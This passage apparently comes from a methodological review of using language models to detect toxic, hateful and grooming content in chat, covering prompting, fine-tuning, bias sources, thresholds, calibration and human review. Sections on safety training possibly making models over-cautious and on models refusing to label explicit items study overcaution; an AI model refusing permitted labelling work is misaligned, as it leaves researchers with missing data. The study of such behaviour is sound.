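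The underlying idea is still plausible. When trained annotators label a tweet in opposite ways, no prompt can make a model match a label that another panel might have reversed. Examples can help when a project has a convention for such cases that the codebook doesn't state clearly. In the task about teachers' replies, people mostly confused neighbouring levels, and a prompt optimised with 200 labelled items substantially improved the model's accuracy. Prompting helped very little on a task where people mostly confused distant categories. By analogy, examples might teach a model the difference between mild and severe insults more easily than they could settle what counts as grooming. This is a hypothesis to test, since the evidence comes from only four tasks, none of them about harmful text.

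### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning lets a model learn from thousands of labelled items instead of the few that fit comfortably in a prompt. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 2,613 Dota 2 messages, 1,173 of them toxic. On 654 other messages, its precision was 95% and its recall 92%, compared with 83% and 91% for GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt.

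The two precision figures aren't directly comparable because about 45% of the messages in DistilBERT's test were toxic, compared with 32% in GPT-4's. DistilBERT also had a lower false-alarm rate, about 4% against 9%, but GPT-4's rate is based on only six false alarms. The researchers estimated that classifying a million messages would cost $5 with DistilBERT and about $1,400 with GPT-4.

Labelled data alone doesn't guarantee a good classifier. DialoGPT, a larger model built for conversation, found only 51% of toxic messages after fine-tuning on the same data. A simpler classifier trained on Wikipedia comments found 61%, and may have missed some of the rest because insults on Wikipedia differ from those in a game.

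The closest example for young people's chat is a model that detects risks in their conversations with AI systems. Yu, Liu and colleagues built it from 12,449 labelled snippets (*YouthSafe*, 2025). They divided real chats from fifteen volunteers aged 13 to 21 into 3,999 snippets, labelled these by hand and found 918 unsafe. A language model wrote the remaining snippets in the dataset to cover rare risks and balance the labels.

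YouthSafe had 88% precision, 89% recall and an F1 of 0.88, while existing moderation systems had F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.73. The comparison favours YouthSafe because it was trained on the researchers' own categories, using the same dataset, and the other systems were not. If half of the test snippets were unsafe, the published scores would imply a false-alarm rate of about 12%. Precision on the volunteers' real chats, where 23% of snippets were unsafe, would then be about 69%. The model's categories also include problems such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, so its scores can't predict how well it would detect one person grooming another.

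For grooming, Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, on PAN12, the dataset of decoy chats. The model reached an F1 of 0.99 at identifying which authors were predators. Fine-tuning required labels for every author and conversation, but PAN12's creators had assigned these by the source of each chat, without judging its content. They labelled chats from the sting operation as predatory and chats from other sites as non-predatory, although Hamm and McKeever warn that some of the latter may contain grooming.

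A model could therefore score very well on PAN12 by recognising the style of the sting chats, so an F1 of 0.99 shows only that the two groups of chats are easy to tell apart.

Prompting is easier to adapt than fine-tuning. If a team changes its codebook, it can edit the prompt in minutes, whereas a fine-tuned classifier needs new labels and retraining. Both approaches need labelled items for a fair test, so the extra work in fine-tuning is mainly producing the training data.

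The amount of labelling needed rises steeply when harm is rare. The Roblox researchers labelled almost as many conversations as DistilBERT had training messages, but only 287 were unsafe. To find 1,173 unsafe conversations, the number of toxic messages in DistilBERT's training set, they would have had to label about 8,000 at random. At a prevalence of 1%, finding that many harmful messages would require labelling about 117,000.

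## Why models flag harmless text and miss harmful text

Models flag some harmless messages because of surface features such as pronouns and slurs, and others because they apply a different definition of the category from the codebook's. They miss harm when it is indirect, when each message looks ordinary by itself, or when the text leaves out a crucial fact. Researchers can show that a feature causes errors by changing only that feature and having the model label the text again. They have done this for several causes of false alarms but for few causes of misses.

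### The word "you"

Yue and Eric Vance compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Haiku flagged 22% of the comments, while at least half of the raters called 7.6% toxic. Among the non-toxic comments, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater, scored against the majority of the others, flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively.

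Length and rudeness don't seem to fully explain the pattern in comments that say "you" a lot, because it also appeared among comments of similar length and among comments that no rater had called toxic or insulting. To test whether the word itself mattered, Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" and had Haiku label both versions. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they". The replies in the table are at least two levels below the opening comment of a thread.

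| Comments | Change | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | "you" to "they" | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| Harmless opening comments | "you" to "they" | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Harmless replies | "they" to "you" | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| Harmless opening comments | "they" to "you" | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Toxic comments | "you" to "they" | 74.0% | 65.1% |

The experiment shows that addressing someone causes some of Haiku's false alarms. The results for the toxic comments are harder to interpret, because a direct insult can become milder when it is rewritten to refer to a third person, and no one rated the rewritten versions.

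Most of Haiku's false alarms had causes other than the word "you". Yue and Vance took a sample of about 60,000 comments and rewrote every comment containing "you" to remove the word. The false-alarm rate fell only from 18.8% to 15.8%, and recall fell from 65.0% to 60.7%. The d′ calculated from these rates was 1.27 both before and after, so removing "you" made Haiku flag fewer comments without making it better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

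All seven language models in the study too often flagged harmless text containing the word "you". The bias also appeared in text from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in dialogues between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party. Children's chat could resemble either kind of text, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### How the bias produced a false finding

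Haiku raised more false alarms deep in a thread because second-person words were more common there. Among the non-toxic news comments, 23% of opening comments contained one, compared with 61% of replies six or more levels down. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points per reply level according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels. Rewriting "you" removed two-thirds of the gap between the two trends, and all of it when the researchers compared only comments within the same thread.

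Haiku's overall agreement with the raters would not have revealed this problem, because a single figure such as kappa doesn't show where the errors fall. Yue and Vance give an invented example in which 10% of comments are toxic at each of seven depths. A model flags 80% of the toxic comments at every depth, but it also flags 5% of the harmless opening comments, rising by one percentage point with each further level. Its kappa is 0.58, and its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level. A model that flagged 8% of harmless comments at every depth would have the same kappa, but its labels would correctly show no rise.

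The same thing happened with real models. Seven models were compared when each flagged about as many comments as the raters had. The two Claude models agreed best with the raters, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.33, but distorted the trend most. Gemma's kappa was only 0.26, yet its trend was indistinguishable from the raters'. Across the wider set of labelling systems in the study, higher agreement usually went with less distortion, so kappa is still informative. But a researcher who compares opening comments with replies, or one game with another, also needs the false-alarm rate for each group.

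Changing the prompt did not narrow the gap between Haiku's trend and the raters'. Haiku's trend exceeded theirs by 1.24 points per level with the standard prompt, and by about 1.5 when the prompt explained that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself. Adding eight labelled examples raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but widened the gap to about 1.5. Letting the model reason at length before answering widened it to 2.07. Yue and Vance instead propose Threadsafe, which corrects the statistic with human labels for a sample of comments.

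### Offensive words, slurs and topics

Offensive words raise the false-alarm rate, but they don't explain all false alarms. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on harmless news comments, and every model flagged comments with offensive terms more often than those without. But models also flag harmless comments that contain no offensive term, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with "Yes you are." Such comments made up about half of GPT-4o's false alarms on the news comments and two other datasets, because most harmless comments don't contain an offensive term.

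Models may wrongly flag short comments because they assume a hostile setting when the text provides none. When Wang and colleagues asked models to imagine who had written a comment and why, the answers involved arguments, conspiracies and politics more for wrongly flagged comments than for correctly passed ones. These answers may not reflect how the models chose their labels, so the researchers also placed topic cues before harmless comments. This changed the false-alarm rate, which is better evidence that topic has a causal effect.

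A model that relies on swear words can miss harmful text as well as flag harmless text. Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, separated hatefulness from profanity in their test texts. Models did worse on harmless swearing and on hate that contained no swear words.

Some systems give positive sentences high hate scores when they contain slurs. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) of the University of Pennsylvania used templates to generate more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups, then scored them with seven systems. Some sentences were positive, such as "All [group] are great people", with either a neutral name or a slur for the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave positive sentences with slurs against Black people hate scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave them scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Positive sentences without slurs averaged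 below 0.02 on most systems.

The templates keep the rest of the sentence the same, so the choice of word must cause the difference in scores. Whether a high score is a false alarm depends on the codebook. Fasching and Lelkes classify these sentences as implicit hate speech because they think a compliment doesn't necessarily cancel a slur. The original study had no human ratings, but the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that they are now comparing the systems with human judgements. A project that labels gaming chat, where friends may insult each other as a joke, needs a rule for such cases and a test of whether its model follows that rule.

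Information about the speaker can also change a label. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that some labels flipped. The share that flipped varied by ethnicity and was smaller for larger models.

### Whether a model follows the codebook

A model partly follows the definition in the prompt, but it also keeps many of the labels it would have given without one. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 messages sampled from each of five main datasets of toxic or hateful text. Each dataset had its own definition, and adding it to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

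The researchers then swapped in definitions from other datasets. With two definitions that required an attack on a protected group, the models flagged 7 and 12 percentage points fewer messages than the reference labels did. With a definition of gaming toxicity that covered any disruptive behaviour, they flagged 13 points more. Only the definition changed, so it must have caused the shift. Naming grooming in the prompt had a similar effect in the Bristol study.

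The definition of hate speech can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. On comments from Fox News, average accuracy ranged from 62% to 78% depending on the definition, while the choice of model typically changed it by about five points. Across the datasets, the Fox News definition gave slightly higher accuracy than each dataset's own definition.

Adding definitions and examples to prompts and optimising them automatically corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made without these changes, and only 20.8% of the errors made with more than 90% stated confidence. The models had been wrong on about 20% of messages, so correcting a third of those errors should have raised accuracy by about seven points. Average accuracy rose by less than two points with any of these prompts, so the new prompts must also have turned about five correct labels into wrong ones for every 100 messages.

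Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, and others may reflect limits in the model's understanding. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* tested two small models with seven definitions of hate speech. Context-dependent cases remained difficult under all seven, so an unsuitable definition was probably not the main problem.

To find out whether models have their own concept of toxicity, Casanova and colleagues asked each one to explain the term. They then used other language models to measure how closely the explanation matched a dataset's definition. Models whose explanations matched more closely tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets). This fits the theory that models apply a concept they have already learned, but doesn't prove it, because the calculation does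 not account for general ability. More capable models may be better at both explaining a concept and applying it.

### Whether safety training makes models over-cautious

After training a model on large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid producing harmful content. This safety training is often said to make models too quick to flag text as well. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) was an early paper to connect over-flagging with exaggerated safety behaviour. In its tests of implicit hate speech detection, Llama 2 and Mixtral over-flagged harmless text that mentioned social groups, but GPT-3.5 did not.

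A proper test would compare the same model immediately before and after safety training, on both harmful and harmless messages. If the training only lowered the model's cutoff for flagging, d′ would stay the same. No one seems to have published such a test. Casanova and colleagues say they could not isolate the effect of safety training because all nine of their models had already gone through instruction training.

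In the closest comparison, *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026) asked models whether people in a given country would recognise a statement as a stereotype. With an English prompt about the United States, Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected only 16% of the statements that weren't recognised there, and Mistral 7B rejected 21%. The versions without instruction training had higher F1 scores, 0.41 compared with 0.27 for Llama and 0.37 compared with 0.30 for Mistral.

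Over-caution could explain this result, but so could other effects of instruction training, which changes much more than safety behaviour. Spliethöver and colleagues also note that Mistral showed a similar pattern to Llama, although Llama was the only open-weight model they tested that had explicit safety training to refuse harmful content. The instruction-trained versions did better in Dutch and Chinese. The researchers suggest this may be because safety training is strongest in English, but they did not test this directly. The task is also unusual, because every statement in the dataset contains a stereotype and the model only has to judge whether people in a particular country would recognise it.

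Two other comparisons count against the claim. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, by Selvaganapathy and Nasim, found that models with more safety training detected hate speech more accurately than "uncensored" models with little of it (69.0% versus 64.1%). When Wang and colleagues tested models on harmless news comments, commercial models had lower false-alarm rates than open-weight ones, and the commercial models probably had more safety training. Neither comparison isolates safety training, since the models also differed in other ways, and a model can be more accurate overall but still raise more false alarms.

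Over-caution therefore remains a plausible explanation for some false alarms, but there isn't enough evidence to choose an "uncensored" model for that reason. A project considering one should compare that model's false-alarm rate and recall with a standard model's, using the project's own labelled messages.

### Harm spread over many messages

Grooming can be hard to recognise from a short excerpt. In the four-message excerpts that Bihani and Rayz used, no more than five of the twelve grooming tactics appeared together. A model that labels each excerpt separately can't combine a compliment in one with a request for secrecy in another. This probably causes misses, but they used only one excerpt length, so we can't tell from their results how many misses longer excerpts would prevent.

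Cutting a chat into fixed blocks can also separate a question from its answer. If the blocks don't overlap, the chance that a boundary splits an exchange is:

chance of a split = (length of the exchange in lines − 1) ÷ length of the block in lines

If an exchange is equally likely to start at any line, one that occupies ten consecutive lines has an 18% chance of being split between two of the 50-line blocks used in the Roblox study. On a busy server, other players' messages might stretch the same exchange over 30 lines, which would raise the chance to 58%. A split doesn't always cause a miss, because one part may be clearly harmful on its own. Researchers could measure the effect by moving the block boundaries and labelling the same chat again.

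### Missing facts

Some messages are harmful only because of facts that the text doesn't contain. Suppose 100 players of an online game send "how old are you?" and five of them are adults looking for children to abuse. Given only those words, a model has no basis for treating the five differently. If it flags all 100 messages, its precision is 5%, and if it flags none, it misses all five. Better instructions can't help unless the prompt also includes more of the conversation or some information about the players.

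The Bristol prompts included participants' ages, which are often missing from real grooming chats. No one seems to have tested how much adding or removing ages in the same chats changes recall.

Very short messages cause a similar problem. Casanova and colleagues examined the errors that models made with very low confidence and found mostly fragments of gaming chat, such as "noob" and "bot". Definitions and examples rarely corrected these errors, probably because the label depended on what had happened in the game.

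### Indirect language

Models miss more hate speech when its meaning is less explicit. *ImpScore* (2024) scored hateful sentences by how implicit they were, then asked GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B whether each was problematic. On two of the three datasets, the detection rate fell steadily as the sentences became more implicit, and it was very low for the most implicit ones. The best models of late 2026 may do much better. The explicit and implicit sentences may also differ in topic or labelling quality, so a stronger test would express the same hostile meaning both explicitly and implicitly.

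Indirect language also caused many of the worst errors in the Purdue tests of grooming detection. Bihani and Rayz attribute part of the problem to words outside the models' vocabulary, but their figures only weakly support this explanation. Such words made up 27% of the text in police chats and 21% in chats with real victims, yet SBERT's overall F1 was about the same on both (0.70 and 0.68). Some users also change their wording to avoid detection.

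### Languages with less training data

Models probably miss more harm in languages that are rare in their training data, but the available tests don't isolate language as the cause. GPT-4.1 missed far more of the abuse in the Balkan comments than in the English ones, but the two sets also differed in topic and in how people had labelled them. To isolate language, researchers would need to translate the same messages and have speakers of each language check that the translations kept the meaning and tone.

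The language of the prompt can also affect how often a model makes mistakes. When Spliethöver and colleagues asked Mistral about stereotypes in the United States, it wrongly accepted about 80% of the unrecognised statements with an English prompt, 72% with a Dutch one and 58% with a Chinese one. Using the local language wasn't always best, so a multilingual project should test its prompt in several languages. The result may not hold for languages with little online text, since Dutch and Chinese both have plenty.

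### Refusals as missing data

Models may refuse to label the most explicit items, as in the Bristol studies, leaving those items without labels. In the Pennsylvania study, Mistral Large frequently refused to score sentences containing slurs. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to rewrite toxic texts without the toxicity. Almost all the models refused texts that were, on average, more toxic than the dataset as a whole. Refusals to label may follow a similar pattern, although rewriting is a different task.

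Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful and that a model refuses to label ten of these and five of the harmless ones. It then flags 32 of the 40 harmful messages that it does label. Its recall depends on how the researchers treat the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 80% (32 of 40) |
| Counted as harmless | 64% (32 of 50) |
| Counted as flags | 84% (42 of 50) |

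Dropping the refusals also lowers the apparent prevalence from 5% to 4.1%. Counting them as flags adds five false alarms, but it is safer for a pre-filter because people then read the refused messages. A paper should state how the researchers handled refusals.

Software can also misidentify refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias in generated text, excluded responses that contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or had fewer than 50 characters. It exempted numerical ratings, which are naturally short, from the length rule. In a labelling project, the length rule would discard a valid answer such as "harmless", and the phrase rule would discard "I cannot see any threat here". Checking for a valid label first avoids both mistakes. Spliethöver and colleagues did this and counted answers without a valid label as wrong, which kept those items in the score.

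### When adding context helps

Context can help models catch harmful text they would otherwise miss, as descriptions of the videos did for the Balkan comments. Showing Haiku the comment that a reply answered raised the share of toxic replies it flagged from 65% to 73% when the earlier comment was civil. When the earlier comment was itself toxic, the share hardly changed (68% without it and 69% with it). Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, flagged only 17% of toxic replies to toxic comments when it saw both, compared with 27% of toxic replies to civil ones. An insult may stand out less in a hostile exchange.

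The same context made one of Haiku's biases worse. Among replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the raters' grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level, although Yue and Vance had expected that including the earlier comment might help a model treat "you" as a normal part of a reply. Rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the gap in exchanges where someone said "you", so something else in those exchanges must also have contributed to it. Sonnet's gap barely changed, but Qwen, which had almost no gap without context, developed one.

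On a subset of about 9,900 replies, the original raters, who saw each reply alone, called 7.2% toxic, while another group who also saw the earlier comment called only 1.2% toxic. The model and the annotators should therefore see the same context.

Adding information about users may have mixed effects too. A user's age could help a model recognise grooming, but the experiment with ethnic markers shows that details about a speaker can change labels when they shouldn't. Researchers can check each addition by labelling the same messages with and without it and counting misses and false alarms separately. They should also compare false-alarm rates across groups of users, because an addition that improves the overall score can still increase errors for one group.

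## Thresholds, confidence and the choice of which errors to accept

A model that labels messages as harmful or not by picking the more probable label flags every message to which it assigns a probability of harm above 50%. Researchers who record only the label accept that threshold by default, no matter how serious false positives and false negatives are for their purposes.

### Opposite errors at the default threshold

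*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open-weight general models, four guard models and three others on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. The items include prompts to chatbots, harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, moral judgements, dialogue and statements about social groups. Each benchmark supplied about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The table covers eight of the general-purpose models. Its last column, d′, is calculated from Hu's average rates and measures how well a model separates harmful items from harmless ones.

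| Model | False-alarm rate | Share of harmful items missed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 1.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 1.2 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 2.2 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 2.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both were also poor at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-4.1-mini were about equally good at this and differed mainly in their thresholds. gpt-4.1-mini missed nearly three times as many harmful items as Qwen2.5-32B and raised less than a third as many false alarms.

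A model's default tendency to flag also depends on how the prompt arranges the options. In Hu's prompt, option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters on three of the benchmarks, Llama's average false-alarm rate fell from 88% to 37%, so much of its over-flagging came from the arrangement of the options. On moral judgements, the swap cut the share of harmful items that OLMo missed from 80% to 2%, but raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%.

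Adding examples can shift a model's scores too. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Laya, a model that returns a probability instead of text, on 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky. When they accompanied each post with the five most similar posts and their labels, the chance that a harmful post scored higher than a harmless one rose from 66% to 72%, but accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. The published figures imply that Laya flagged almost twice as many posts as before. It would have needed a new threshold to benefit from its improved ranking.

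### Ways to obtain a score

A classifier that returns only a label gives one combination of precision and recall. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, an audit of 540,000 tweets, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) could try every threshold on the scores of older classifiers. GPT-5.1 returned only a label for each tweet, with high recall and very low precision, so they could not trade one for the other.

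The most detailed score comes from the probabilities of the label tokens:

probability of harm = P("harmful") ÷ (P("harmful") + P("harmless"))

Some companies don't reveal these probabilities. Hu could read them for gpt-4.1-mini but not for gpt-5.4-mini, which reasons before it answers.

Researchers can instead ask the model to state a rating, such as a confidence from 0 to 100, but models tend to repeat the same few numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify the sentiment of short texts. It used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers were 95%. Setting aside the 23.6% of texts with the lowest confidence gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold set aside 39.7% and gave 98.7% accuracy. Averaging the possible digits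 of each rating, weighted by their token probabilities, made it possible to reach 98% by setting aside 28.1%, but this again requires access to those probabilities.

A graded scale is coarser still, since the four grades in the Roblox prompt allow only three cutoffs. The fourth method asks the same question several times and counts how often the model flags the item. Four runs give five possible scores and cost about four times as much as one. In Hu's test, agreement across five runs was worse than token probabilities at identifying errors for all six open-weight models. Stated ratings were also worse, but by less, so they are a reasonable substitute when token probabilities aren't available.

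### How costs set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful. If the model flags it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If the model passes it, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a message is a 50% probability that it is harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, and if a miss is 100 times as bad, it is about 1%. About ten of every 11 messages just above the 9% threshold are harmless. Low precision can therefore be a deliberate choice, provided that a false alarm really is much less serious than a miss.

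The rule changes slightly when a person reviews every flagged message, because reading a harmful message takes time too. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, flagging is worthwhile when *p* is above C(review) ÷ C(miss). If C(miss) is ten times C(review), that threshold is 10%.

Any threshold for flagging grooming implies how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, though nobody can say exactly what that number should be. Under the first rule, the implied number is (1 − threshold) ÷ threshold. A 50% threshold therefore treats a missed case as no worse than a false alarm, which few child-safety teams would accept if asked. Teams can set a lower threshold for grooming than for swearing, as long as the model scores them separately.

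When the consequences of errors are too uncertain to determine a threshold, the number of available reviewers can determine it instead. Reviewers read the highest-scoring messages first and stop when they run out of time. In the Twitter audit, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores from the best older classifiers. Roughly one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful, compared with one in 345 (0.29%) overall.

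### Overconfidence

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the messages scored at 9% really are harmful. *Calibration error* measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, define it by sorting items into bands of similar confidence:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of items in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

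Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to the label it chose. Suppose a model is 95% confident on 800 of 1,000 items and gets 80% of them right, and is 65% confident on the other 200 and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, so its calibration error, weighted by the share of items in each group, is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 percentage points.

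The six open-weight general models in Hu's study were on average 94% confident but only 74% accurate. Calibration error ranged from 12.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.8 for Llama. OLMo had the second-lowest error, 12.7 points, but missed more than half of the harm, so low overall calibration error doesn't mean a model is good at finding harm. The overall figure can also hide large differences between harmful and harmless items. Llama's error was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones.

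Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. It divides the log odds of harm by a number *T*, which researchers fit on labelled items:

log odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

corrected *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds ÷ *T*))

The same arithmetic controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but here researchers apply it to recorded probabilities after labelling. When *T* is 6, a probability of 99% becomes 68%, and 1% becomes 32%. Hu's fitted values of *T* ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on items not used for the fitting.

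Temperature scaling can change labels when the threshold isn't the default 50%. Under the 9% rule, a message with a raw score of 1% would not be flagged, but it would be after scaling raises its score to 32%. Labels at the default threshold stay the same, because a probability above 50% stays above 50%. The ranking also stays the same, because dividing the log odds by a positive number preserves their order.

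A single temperature *T* can't fix a model that leans strongly towards one label. Llama's calibration error was still about 12 points after temperature scaling. Adding a constant, also fitted on labelled items, to the log odds can shift all the probabilities up or down.

### Calibration when harm is rare

Probabilities calibrated on a balanced test are too high for ordinary chat. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses a simulated example to show that even the best possible classifier needs correcting when the shares of the two classes change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the correction in terms of odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

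new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in the new data ÷ odds of harm in the test data)

A probability of 80% on a balanced test means odds of 4 to 1. At 1% prevalence, the odds fall to 4 × (1 ÷ 99), which is a probability of about 4%. A message would need a balanced-test probability of about 91% to pass the 9% threshold at that prevalence.

This correction assumes that only the prevalence differs. If the test contained unusually difficult harmless messages, the corrected probabilities will still be wrong. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), whose data included the HateXplain posts, most of the improvement came from recalibrating on labelled items, and less from adjusting for prevalence. Calibration also varies across models, tasks and prompts, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), so a project should check it on its own labelled messages.

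### Guard models

Guard models had fewer false alarms than most of the general models in *Safety-Flag*, but some missed much more of the harmful text. The table leaves out the moral judgements, which guard models are not built to detect. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B are averages over the same six benchmarks.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Share of harmful items missed | Calibration error (points) |
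|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (general) | 20% | 9% | 14 |

The six general models averaged 32.9% false alarms and 18.2% misses. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average false alarm rate would be about 23%. WildGuard had the best balance of errors, but its training data, like Aegis's, overlapped with one of the benchmarks. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. A team that wants to use a guard model to detect grooming should first check that the model's policy covers it.

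Liu and colleagues found overconfidence in guard models too. They tested nine models on 12 benchmarks of conversations with chatbots, and the lowest average calibration error of any model was 14.4 points on users' prompts and 11.4 on chatbots' replies. On prompts that disguised harmful requests to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 points.

### Which model costs least

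Hu combines the two error rates with prevalence to calculate the average cost per message, measured in false alarms. Here λ is the number of false alarms that would cost as much as one miss:

cost = (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate

Among the six general models, OLMo has the lowest weighted error at 1% prevalence, even if a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. With the same weighting, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error at 10% prevalence, and Gemma does at 50%.

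At 1% prevalence, however, flagging nothing is better than using either model if a missed harmful text counts ten times as much as a false alarm (λ = 10). OLMo's weighted error is then 0.15, compared with 0.10 for flagging nothing. A model is worth using only if λ is higher than the number of false alarms it raises for each correct flag, which at this prevalence is about 21 for OLMo and 12 for gpt-5.4-mini.

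Hu's comparison also keeps every model at its default threshold, which favours OLMo when harm is rare. If the scores follow the normal distributions on which d′ is based, raising Qwen2.5-32B's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched OLMo's would leave it with about 83% recall, compared with OLMo's 46%. Teams should therefore choose the model that best separates harmful from harmless messages, then set its threshold.

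### Sending uncertain items to people

A team can accept the model's labels when its confidence is high and send the other items to people, instead of choosing one threshold. Hu ranked items by confidence and measured the error rate on the half with the highest confidence, which would stay automated.

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the confident half | Share of errors sent to people |
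|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

Reviewing a random half would reach 50% of the errors, so confidence helped for every model, but much less for OLMo and Llama. In Mazzoni and Failla's test, confidence was useful for Jev but not for Laya. Jev was at least 80% confident on 72% of the Bluesky posts and right about 94% of those, compared with 87% of all posts. Laya was that confident on only 19% of posts, and its accuracy on them was 63%, slightly below its overall 66%.

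Combining several signals can work better than using one. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a simple statistical model to estimate the chance that a language model's label is correct. The estimate is based on token probabilities, stated confidence, and two extra answers the language model can give, one for missing evidence and one for cases the policy doesn't settle. When the estimate is too low, the label goes to a person.

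The researchers set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an uncaught error, based on reviewers' pay and the business a company would lose through mistakes. They compared the learned rule with rules that used only one measure of token probability. On text labelled by GPT-4o mini, the learned rule cost $38 and sent 148 items to review, while the best single-measure rule cost $132 and sent 331. On short videos, the learned rule cost $22 and the best single-measure rule cost $37. The learned rule saved no money on videos labelled by the open-weight Qwen and Llama models.

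These dollar figures are useful only for comparing review rules with each other, because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of the error and then also subtracts it. If each saving is counted once, the published figures imply a cost of about $123 for the learned rule on text, $219 for the single-measure rule and $127 for no review. The learned rule found about as many errors as the single-measure rule with fewer than half the reviews, but it saved only about $4 compared with no review.

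That result depends on the low cost of errors relative to reviews. At a review-to-error cost ratio of 0.64, reviewing a label is worthwhile only if it has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. If an error cost 100 times as much as a review, as a missed case of grooming well might, that threshold would fall to 1%.

### Confident misses

Reviewing uncertain items doesn't catch errors that a model makes with confidence. Suppose an adult is slowly winning a child's trust without using any sexual language, and a model gives the conversation a 1% probability of harm. The model is 99% confident that the conversation is harmless, so no reviewer sees it, and the error goes unnoticed unless someone reports the adult. Temperature scaling might raise the 1% to 32%, but it would do the same for every harmless conversation with that score, so it wouldn't help reviewers tell them apart.

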